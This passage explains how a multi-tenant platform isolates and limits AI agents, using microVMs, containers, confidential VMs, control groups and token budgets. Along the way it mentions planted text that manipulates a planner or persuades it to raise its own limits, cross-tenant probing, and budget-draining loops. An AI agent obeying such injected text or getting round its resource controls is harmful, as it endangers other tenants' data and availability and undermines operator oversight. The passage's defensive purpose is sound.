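Other limits apply to the platform's whole AWS account. By default, the account can have 5,000 active sessions in each of two American regions and 2,500 in each other region, and it can start 25 new sessions per second. The platform can ask AWS to raise these quotas, but all its tenants share them. If North's software opened 5,000 sessions, which would take at least 200 seconds, South's accountant could not start one. AWS leaves it to the platform to limit the number of sessions per user.

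#### Starting from a snapshot

V2 also changes how a session starts. It prepares the agent once, saves a snapshot of the ready machine and restores a copy for each new session. According to AWS's *microVMs*, startup time no longer depends on the size of the agent's software. But updating the agent takes several minutes instead of seconds. The older version, V1, remains the default.

Copies of the same snapshot begin with the same memory. If the agent's startup code generates a secret key before the snapshot, North's and South's sessions will both have that key. In its instructions for Lambda MicroVMs, another service that uses snapshots, AWS tells developers to generate secrets and random values only after the machine has started. For the same reason, the startup code must not load any tenant's data. If it loaded North's supplier list, every session for South would begin with a copy.

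After an update, sessions that are already running can keep using the old snapshot for up to eight hours. If the update fixes a security flaw, the platform should stop these sessions instead of waiting for them to end.

#### Sessions on shared machines

Not every AgentCore session gets its own microVM. Since August 2026, AWS has also offered a type called Instances, which runs agents on larger virtual machines in the customer's account. Sessions can last up to 14 days, and up to 20 agents can share an instance. This suits agents that work together on a long task for one tenant. If the platform put North's and South's agents on the same instance, they would no longer have separate machines.

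### Why one Amazon team returned to containers

AgentCore also includes Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code for agents. AWS gives each of its sessions a microVM too. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the Amazon team behind the paper stopped using the tool.

The team trains coding models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts many programming tasks in separate sandboxes, tests score the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Each task needs its own prepared set of software. When the team used it, Code Interpreter offered only one machine size (two virtual processors, 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk) and did not accept custom software images.

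Code Interpreter also limited an account to 1,000 concurrent sessions by default, while one of the team's later training campaigns ran up to 1,728 attempts at once. The team obtained higher limits for starting and using sessions, but the default limit for stopping them was 30 requests per second. When many attempts ended together, the team's software sent about 117 stop requests per second, including retries, and some attempts timed out.

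These limits applied to one service at one time and are weak evidence about microVMs in general. The team's replacement, Sandman, creates containers through Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across many machines. In two weeks, it created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. Yan and colleagues used containers partly because microVMs would have required either physical servers or nested virtualization (running virtual machines inside other virtual machines). gVisor supports only part of the packet filter that Sandman uses to block network traffic.

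#### One organisation and many tenants

Sandman's security is much weaker than AgentCore's. Code written by the model runs with administrator rights inside a container that shares an OS kernel with other jobs, and no seccomp filter restricts its system calls. Yan and colleagues do not claim that Sandman protects against a malicious neighbour.

Using containers can be reasonable for training within a single organisation. The sandboxes contain programming tasks, the most likely damage is a wrong score or a failed training run, and the organisation that saves money by using containers also bears that damage. On the accounting platform, the operator would save the money while South would risk having its ledger exposed, perhaps by someone at North who is looking for a flaw in the kernel.

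The team found two security failures, neither involving the kernel. In one check, an unrelated container ran commands in sandboxes whose outgoing traffic the team had blocked, because nothing checked who was sending the commands. In another, all six containers labelled as having no internet access could reach the internet, because the label worked only in a modified version of the software that was not in use.

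Both failures came from missing network rules, so they could also have happened with microVMs. Sandman now requires a separate password-like token for each sandbox and installs rules for incoming and outgoing traffic. With both sets of rules, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

#### Cleaning up or starting again

AgentCore destroys a microVM after use. Sandman can instead reuse the sandboxes in which it tests finished code. Tests can change installed packages or leave programs running, and the usual commands for resetting a code folder don't undo this. Sandman therefore records a sandbox's original state and checks the sandbox against that record after each use. It then restores what has changed or deletes the sandbox. It reuses a sandbox at most eight times.

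How well this works depends on the tasks. Only 8 of 64,199 checks required a new sandbox on one set, but 23.7% did on another, often because the tests had rebuilt files. The comparison also covers only the items on Sandman's list. If the list omits something, a training run might get a wrong score, whereas South could inherit a file or a hidden program from North. Separate tenants should therefore get new sandboxes.

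In a comparison of training runs, reusing containers reduced the number created per test by 29%, but the containers sat idle between uses. When Yan and colleagues replayed eight recorded runs, creating a new container for each test took the least container time overall.

Destroying sandboxes can fail as well. If a program stops waiting for a sandbox, the sandbox may start anyway, with nothing assigned to delete it. One stress test of Sandman left 5,904 such containers until a final cleanup. In a test of OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative, 191 of 215 cancelled requests left a sandbox running. On a shared platform, an abandoned sandbox could hold a tenant's keys and use memory that other tenants need. Sandman now tracks each request until it has delivered or deleted the sandbox. A time limit such as AgentCore's would eventually stop any sandbox this misses.

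### Omega's nested isolation

Confidential virtual machines, which Airlock uses, also protect tenants from a malicious cloud operator, but giving one to each agent slows startup and limits how many agents a server can run. In measurements from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, starting one took about 18 seconds. AMD's version allows only about 500 on one server.

In a simulation with 10,000 agents and a million prompts, the median delay before an agent could run was 1.8 seconds when each agent had its own confidential virtual machine, twice as long as with containers. The slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds, 22.5 times as long as with containers.

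The paper's own system, Omega, puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and isolates them from each other inside it. It uses a feature of AMD processors that divides a virtual machine into privilege levels and controls which memory each level can access:

- Level 0, the most privileged, contains a small monitor. It checks the software that starts and sets the memory permissions for the other levels.
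- Level 1 contains the Trusted Agent Platform, which manages memory, storage and connections, and the orchestrator, which serves as the platform kernel. The orchestrator checks every tool call and every message between agents against a policy.
- Level 2 contains the agents and the service that runs the language model. Agents have no direct access to the network or disk.

Even if a planted sentence manipulates North's planner, the planner cannot change the policy, because the processor blocks level 2 from accessing level 1. Omega extends this protection to the model by using graphics processors that also shield their memory from the cloud operator.

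The boundary between North and South is weaker than the one between North and the orchestrator. The processor has too few privilege levels to give each agent its own, so both firms' agents run at level 2. The Trusted Agent Platform separates them with page tables, which determine what memory each program can use. A flaw in this software could expose both tenants, much as a flaw in a shared OS kernel could. An operator could avoid this by giving each tenant one confidential machine for all its agents, but the hardware would then limit each server to about 500 tenants.

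Omega also speeds up attestation by measuring the parts that rarely change, such as the platform and the model, only once. For each request, it adds measurements of the input, the user's policy and the result.

According to the paper, Omega performs as well as systems without confidential computing, and messages between its agents take less than a tenth as long as messages between separate confidential machines. The second result is plausible because Omega's agents exchange messages through shared memory and don't have to encrypt them for a network. The paper excludes denial of service and side channels, such as leaks through timing or shared processor caches. Both risks matter more when competing tenants share a machine.

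### Startup, memory and density

The available figures come from different tests, so the table gives only a rough comparison:

| Boundary | Time to start | Memory | Density or quota | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container, measured by Yan and colleagues in 2026 | 2.18 s | 8 GiB reserved for a typical coding task | 21 such tasks on one type of server | Unmodified software images |
| gVisor, tested by Perot and Chen in April 2026 | – | – | – | Chrome, Docker and graphics processors work, some with special settings |
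| Firecracker microVM, 2020 | Under 0.125 s | Under 5 MB of overhead | – | Linux guests on hardware with virtualization |
| CubeSandbox microVM, measured by Yan and colleagues in 2026 | 0.08 s from a snapshot | 1 GiB | – | Physical server or nested virtualization |
| AgentCore V2 microVM, described by AWS in November 2026 | – | Baseline of 1–8 GB, up to 32 GB at peaks | 5,000 sessions per account in two regions | Software images up to 10 GB |
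| One confidential machine per agent, from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* | 18.12 s | – | About 500 per server | AMD processors with this feature |

MicroVMs can start as quickly as containers. Wang and Zheng started a Docker container in about a quarter of a second, so most of Sandman's 2.18 seconds probably goes to finding a server and setting up the network. CubeSandbox, an open-source system, skips most of the startup by restoring a snapshot.

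When 10,000 sandboxes were requested at once, Sandman delivered all of them within 308 seconds, while CubeSandbox delivered 7,740. Yan and colleagues had tuned Sandman more carefully and had to switch off one of CubeSandbox's health checks, so the result does not show that microVMs cope worse with heavy demand.

Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on a server more than startup time does. One of Sandman's servers has enough processors for 46 coding sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. In sampled runs, the sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action. Another sample of 198 sandboxes used an average of 1.9% of their reserved memory. Replacing the containers with microVMs would not free the unused memory if each microVM still reserved 8 GiB.

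## Memory, processor and model-call limits set at the start

A platform can limit each sandbox's memory without reserving that amount for it. More sandboxes then fit on a machine, but together they can use up its memory. On Linux, the kernel enforces these limits through control groups.

### How control groups work

A control group is a set of processes whose combined use of a resource the kernel counts and limits. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes the current version. The groups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one of them. A new process joins the group of the process that started it, so a planner cannot escape its limits by starting helper processes. A limit on one group also applies to all groups below it in the tree, and settings in those groups cannot override it.

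The accounting platform could use the following tree, with invented values:

```
platform
  north            memory.max 16G    pids.max 2000
    planner-1      memory.high 400M  memory.max 512M
                   cpu.max 50000 100000   pids.max 64
    planner-2      ...
  south            memory.max 16G    pids.max 2000
    planner-1      ...
```

The two numbers for `cpu.max` are microseconds. They allow 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, or half a processor.

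| Setting | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | Memory, as a soft limit | The kernel slows the group's processes and makes them release memory, but kills none of them |
| `memory.max` | Memory, as a hard limit | The kernel tries to free memory in the group and kills a process there if it cannot free enough |
| `cpu.max` | Processor time per period | The group's processes wait for the next period |
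| `pids.max` | Number of processes and threads | Attempts to start another one fail, and the existing ones continue |

These controls are off by default, so the platform has to enable them at each level of the tree.

The tenant level matters because one tenant can run many planners. When several groups compete for a processor, the kernel can divide processor time among them by weight. If every planner had its own equally weighted group directly under `platform`, North could start 50 planners and receive 50 times as much processor time as South's only planner. If each firm has one equally weighted group instead, each gets half the processor time.

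### Caps and reservations

A cap is the most memory a sandbox may use, while a reservation sets memory aside so that nothing else can use it. Because a cap doesn't reserve memory, a planner below its cap can still fail to get more, as with WebAssembly's memory limits. To guarantee reservations, the platform has to refuse any new sandbox that would push their total above the machine's capacity, or it will overcommit the machine.

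Both protect South's availability but not its secrets. In variant 1, the request for South's ledger takes one tool call and perhaps a few hundred kilobytes, so no sensible cap would prevent it. A low limit on tool calls could reduce how much data North obtains, but the first successful call would already be a breach.

### What coding agents use

An operator has to know what agents need to choose a cap. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code on 111 software tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each run had its own container with no resource limits.

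Operating-system work took 55–60% of the total time, with 31–48% spent starting the container and the agent and 13–24% spent on tool calls. The model's reasoning took the remaining 40–45%.

Memory limited how many agents could share the machine, while processor use averaged below 14% of one core. An agent used about 185 MB at rest, and a tool call such as a test run could raise this to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 MB and averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4 from a single run. Peaks across all tasks ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB, so no single cap fits them all.

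Past behaviour predicted resource use poorly. Three runs of the same task took 222, 259 and 402 seconds and produced different solutions. The number of conversation rounds had almost no correlation with peak memory.

### Sixteen sandboxes or a hundred

Suppose a host has 64 GiB of memory for sandboxes, and every sandbox uses memory like that extreme task, peaking at 4 GiB and averaging 0.26 GiB.

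If the platform reserves the peak, it can admit 64 / 4 = 16 sandboxes. Together they use 16 × 0.26 = 4.16 GiB on average, or 6.5% of the memory.

If it only caps each sandbox at 4 GiB and admits 100, average use rises to 26 GiB, or 41%. With *k* sandboxes at their peak and the rest at the average, the total is

4*k* + 0.26(100 − *k*) GiB.

If ten sandboxes reach peak memory use at the same time, they need 63.4 GiB, which just fits. Eleven need 67.1 GiB, so the kernel has to kill a process even though every sandbox is within its cap. That process may belong to South even if North caused the shortage.

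Zheng and colleagues found that peak demand occurs less than 2% of the time. If each sandbox peaked 2% of the time, independently of the others, 11 or more would peak at the same time in about one moment out of 180,000. If a moment lasts a second, that would happen roughly every two days.

But real agents are not independent. Accountants may all start their agents on Monday morning, and a hostile person at North could trigger 11 peaks on purpose.

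### A limit for each tool call

Zheng and colleagues' AgentCgroup gives every shell command its own control group inside the agent's group. A small wrapper creates the group when the command starts, records its peak memory and removes it afterwards. The agent's total limit still applies, but a file listing and a test suite can have different limits.

Before running a command, the agent can declare its expected memory use, for example "high" for a test suite. The wrapper turns this into a soft limit. A planner that always declares "high" can use more memory per command, but only within its own total limit.

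AgentCgroup uses eBPF programs to react inside the kernel, because a monitoring program outside it would take tens of milliseconds to respond. When memory runs short, these programs first delay allocations by lower-priority groups and then freeze their processes. Freezing preserves the agent's work, whereas killing the container can destroy the conversation stored in it. But a frozen process keeps the memory it already has, so freezing only prevents further growth.

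If the kernel kills a command anyway, the wrapper adds an explanation to the error output that gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller scope. The planner could then run 20 tests at a time instead of the whole suite, whereas an ordinary failure message might have led it to repeat the same command.

#### What the replay tested

The evaluation replayed three recorded memory traces, one high-priority and two low-priority, at 50 times their original speed. Their combined peak demand was about 1,233 MB.

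With 1,100 MB of memory available, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes when AgentCgroup was off. With AgentCgroup on, all three processes finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. With 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup reduced the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority process's memory requests from 71 to 50 milliseconds.

These results support the kernel controls on a very small scale. An agent can change its plan after an error message, but a recorded trace is fixed, so the test does not evaluate the declarations or the feedback. Zheng and colleagues leave tests with live agents to future work. Their prototype also needs changes to Linux that were still under review.

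### TideSand and TenonAgent

Two systems from November 2026 are designed to fit more sandboxes on a machine by controlling when tool calls run. Both rely on sandboxes being mostly idle while their agents wait for the model.

#### Holding back the model's reply

*TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) routes all model traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy holds any reply that contains a demanding tool call until the host has enough free capacity, and the delay looks to the agent like a slow model.

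TideSand predicts a call's processor use from the highest peak in the sandbox's last three calls. If the prediction is at least half the sandbox's limit, TideSand reserves the whole limit for that call. It releases the call only if current use, calls released moments ago and the new reservation together fit within 70% of the host's processors.

When memory use exceeds 90%, TideSand moves the memory of sandboxes that are waiting for the model to disk, then reads it back before releasing the next tool call. As a last resort, it stops selected calls and restores their sandboxes from a saved copy. This affected fewer than 0.5% of calls.

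In tests with recorded model replies and real tool calls, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation. Its main advantage over simple overcommitment was accurate timing. On a benchmark that rewards fast programs, overcommitment raised the scores of identical solutions by an average of 77%, while TideSand lowered them by an average of 4%. Accurate timing matters mainly to agents that measure the speed of their own programs.

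#### Removing idle sandboxes

*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conversation in a controller outside the sandbox. When memory runs short, the controller can save an idle sandbox's files, delete the sandbox and build a new one for the next action. It does this only if nothing essential exists only in a running process. In live tests on software tasks, 93.4% of the pauses between actions met this condition.

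Before an action starts, a statistical model predicts its average memory *A* and its peak *P*. TenonAgent then charges the action

(1 − *α*)*A* + *αP*,

where *α* rises from 0 to 1 as the memory budget fills. On a half-full host, an action with an average of 0.26 GiB and a peak of 4 GiB would count as 2.13 GiB. TenonAgent is therefore optimistic while there is plenty of room and becomes more cautious as the host fills up.

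The predictor missed about 17% of the actions that needed more than 1 GiB. TenonAgent therefore also measures memory growth every 100 milliseconds. If memory becomes critically short, TenonAgent gives processor time to at most one of the sandboxes whose memory use is still growing. Without this control, three out-of-memory failures occurred in a test where the full system had none.

All tasks succeeded in short bursts, even when their combined peak demand reached 8.6 times the host's memory. The hundred sandboxes in the example have a combined peak demand of 6.25 times their host's memory. On a host with 8 GB, one set of tasks took 7.9 minutes with control and 43.4 minutes without any. Most of these tests replayed recorded actions, but live runs, repeated five times per configuration, also finished faster, with similar accuracy.

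#### How fair the comparisons with AgentCgroup are

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AgentCgroup took 293.4 minutes to finish tasks that took TenonAgent 7.9 minutes. They attribute the difference to AgentCgroup's fixed soft limit of 400 MB for tasks in the "low" category. Commands that needed more memory kept moving data to and from disk and made little progress.

This shows how much damage a soft limit can do when it is too low, but it is weak evidence about AgentCgroup's full design, which lets the agent declare its needs for every command and respond to feedback. Li and colleagues also had to change AgentCgroup for their comparison, because they could not create a group for each command, and they imitated the agent's response by raising the limit after 30 seconds.

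### How one tenant's load affects another

Adaptive limits let one tenant's behaviour affect another's. If North's agents run demanding calls, TideSand may hold South's replies for longer. TenonAgent may delete South's idle sandbox because North's sandboxes are growing, so South has to wait for a new one. AgentCgroup slows low-priority groups when a high-priority group needs memory.

If admitting a tool call counts as a decision, these effects conflict with the independence between tenants that Faramesh requires. They also create another covert channel of the kind Lampson described, because South could infer from its own waiting times when North is busy.

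None of the three evaluations includes a tenant that tries to harm the others. TideSand considers the oldest waiting call first but lets a later call go ahead if only the later one fits. TenonAgent normally favours small actions. Neither rule gives each tenant a fixed share, so a tenant could gain an advantage by submitting many calls or splitting large ones. A program left running in the background could also start a burst when the proxy has no model reply to hold.

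A fixed memory cap for each tenant keeps such bursts from affecting other tenants. Suppose North and South each run 50 of the hundred sandboxes, and the platform caps each firm at 32 GiB. If six of North's sandboxes peak together, they need 35.4 GiB, so the kernel kills one of North's processes and South keeps its memory.

This protection makes failures more frequent. Under the same assumption of independent peaks, each firm would exceed its share at about one moment in 2,100, compared with one in 180,000 for the whole host. An operator could apply TideSand or TenonAgent within each firm's share to reduce these failures without letting the firms compete for memory.

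### Limits on tokens, money and steps

Operating-system caps don't limit the computation used by calls to a remote model, because it happens on another machine. Sharma and Shah therefore recommend that the agent reason in bounded slices, with the platform deciding after each one whether the agent may continue.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public reports about 21 agent frameworks and related projects. Some retry loops cost thousands of dollars before anyone noticed. Because Khan searched specifically for failures, the collection does not show how common overspending is.

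The platform can enforce a budget at any point that every model call must pass, such as the host function `call_model` in the WebAssembly design or a proxy like TideSand's. Several limits are useful there because each one misses something:

| Limit | Who counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The proxy, using the provider's reports | Differences in price between models |
| Money | The proxy, with a current price list | Cheap calls that achieve nothing |
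| Steps | The proxy or platform kernel | The size of each step |
| Subagents | The software that starts them | How much each one spends |
| Elapsed time | A timer outside the sandbox | Fast spending before the deadline |

#### Reserving the cost before the call

A budget check after a model call comes too late to stop that call from exceeding the budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that reserves the maximum number of tokens before each call and later replaces the reservation with the reported use. It also counts these tokens against the budget of every ancestor of the calling agent, so helpers together cannot exceed the budget of the agent that started them.

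Checking the remaining balance isn't enough when calls run in parallel. If $1 remains, two helpers can both read that balance and each start an 80-cent call. In Khan's test, helpers sharing a counter exceeded the budget in all 30 runs without a lock, but never with a proper one.

Khan also wrote a Rust library that stops a program from compiling if it copies a budget or spends it twice. This prevents programmers' mistakes, but a hostile planner loop could call the model without the library. A shared platform therefore has to keep the budget outside the loop.

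The budget reserved for a model call must cover its actual cost. Khan's default estimate was typically four to six times too high, so it could block a call that the remaining budget would have covered. A more exact count added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Some reasoning models produce hidden tokens that the provider bills for but the usual output limit does not cover. For these models, the platform must also use the provider's own limit on reasoning.

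#### Dividing a budget among subagents

Without further limits, subagents can multiply token use. If every agent can start three subagents, for four levels, one agent leads to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 others. If each of the 121 agents received a full budget of 2 million tokens, together they could use 242 million.

*Concordat* (2026) subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could assign a helper −1,000 tokens and gain 1,000 itself. The next version rejected negative amounts.

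#### Detecting unusual growth

*Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks that run up an agent's bill, combines total limits with an alarm for sudden growth in input tokens from one round to the next. In its moderate setting, the alarm triggers if the input grows by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first input.

A planner stuck on a damaged invoice would not trigger this alarm. In the first section's example, the context starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per round, which looks normal. The moderate limit of 50,000 tokens per session would stop the planner at its seventh call. But it would also stop a planner working correctly through a long list of invoices, so the platform has to adjust the limit to the task.

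### Variant 2, from start to stop

Suppose North's planner runs in the control group shown earlier and has a budget of 2 million input tokens, 100 model calls and 30 minutes. It opens the damaged invoice first, and each round takes ten seconds.

1. The planner proposes to open the file. The tool returns an error, which the loop adds to the context.
2. Before the next model call, the proxy reserves its tokens. They fit, so the call goes ahead, and the model proposes to open the same file again.
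3. After 58 calls, the planner has sent 1,943,000 tokens. This has taken just under ten minutes.
4. The 59th call needs another 63,000 tokens, which would bring the total to 2,006,000. The proxy refuses it without contacting the model.
5. The platform stops the planner and reports to the accountant which file caused the problem and which invoices remain.

The failed attempts cost North $3.89 at $2 per million input tokens, the price Li and colleagues list for GPT-6 Sol. Without the token budget, the call limit would have stopped the planner after about 17 minutes.

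The operating-system limits would not have ended the loop, because its stored history grew by only about a quarter of a megabyte and a processor quota slows a program without stopping it. The limits are still useful in step 5, where a faulty loop might respond to the refusal by calling the proxy thousands of times per second. Until the platform stops the loop, the quota prevents it from taking South's processor time.

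A rule against repeating a failed action could stop the planner much sooner, perhaps after the third attempt. But it could also interrupt legitimate work. In the AgentCgroup study, 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs contained at least three consecutive shell calls with the same test command, and some of these were probably ordinary cycles of editing and testing. The longest series had 56 repetitions.

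South also needs its own budget. If both firms use the platform's single account with the model provider, a spending limit on that account applies to their combined calls. North's stuck planner could use up the limit and leave South unable to call the model.

### Who may raise a limit

A planner must not be able to raise its own limits, because planted text could persuade it to do so. In control groups, the files that contain a group's limits belong to the parent group. Heo explains that the platform can let a program create subgroups and divide its resources among them without giving it write access to its own limits. The program also cannot move its processes outside its own group and subgroups.

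Some tasks need more than the operator expected. The planner can then request an increase, and someone outside the sandbox decides whether to grant it. Who should decide depends on whom the increase affects. North's accountant can approve another $5 of model calls, since North pays for them. Giving North more memory on a shared host may leave less for South, so only the platform's operator should approve it, and only after checking how much is free.

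Restarts must not reset the budget, as the WebAssembly fuel example showed. Lowering a cap during a run can also be dangerous. If the operator sets the hard memory limit below what a group already uses, the kernel may kill one of its processes.

### What a killed task leaves unfinished

When the kernel kills a process for lack of memory, the rest of its group may keep running, and North's loop could then wait for a tool that no longer exists. Setting `memory.oom.group` makes the kernel kill the whole group instead. The platform can also kill a group itself through `cgroup.kill`, including any processes that are just starting. Once the group is empty, the kernel notifies the platform, which can then clean up.

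Work outside the machine continues after the platform stops a planner. If the platform stops North's planner just after the ledger tool has sent an entry, the ledger server may still save the entry, although the planner never receives the result. A new planner that starts from the invoice list may then book the same invoice again. Restoring a sandbox in TideSand carries a similar risk, because it does not undo a request that has already reached a server. The ledger's rule against repeated invoice numbers would prevent the double booking, or the new planner could check the ledger first.

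Sharma and Shah want the platform to cancel open requests, revoke the agent's temporary credentials, close its sessions and write a final log entry. If it cannot cancel a request, it should record how to correct the result. For North, this could mean marking the invoice as "possibly booked" and asking the accountant to check.

The token usage of the last model call may also be unknown, because providers do not always report it when a client breaks off a reply. When the usage is unknown, *Agent libOS* counts the full reservation against the budget. North may then lose part of its budget for tokens the model never produced, but repeated crashes cannot give its planner uncounted calls.
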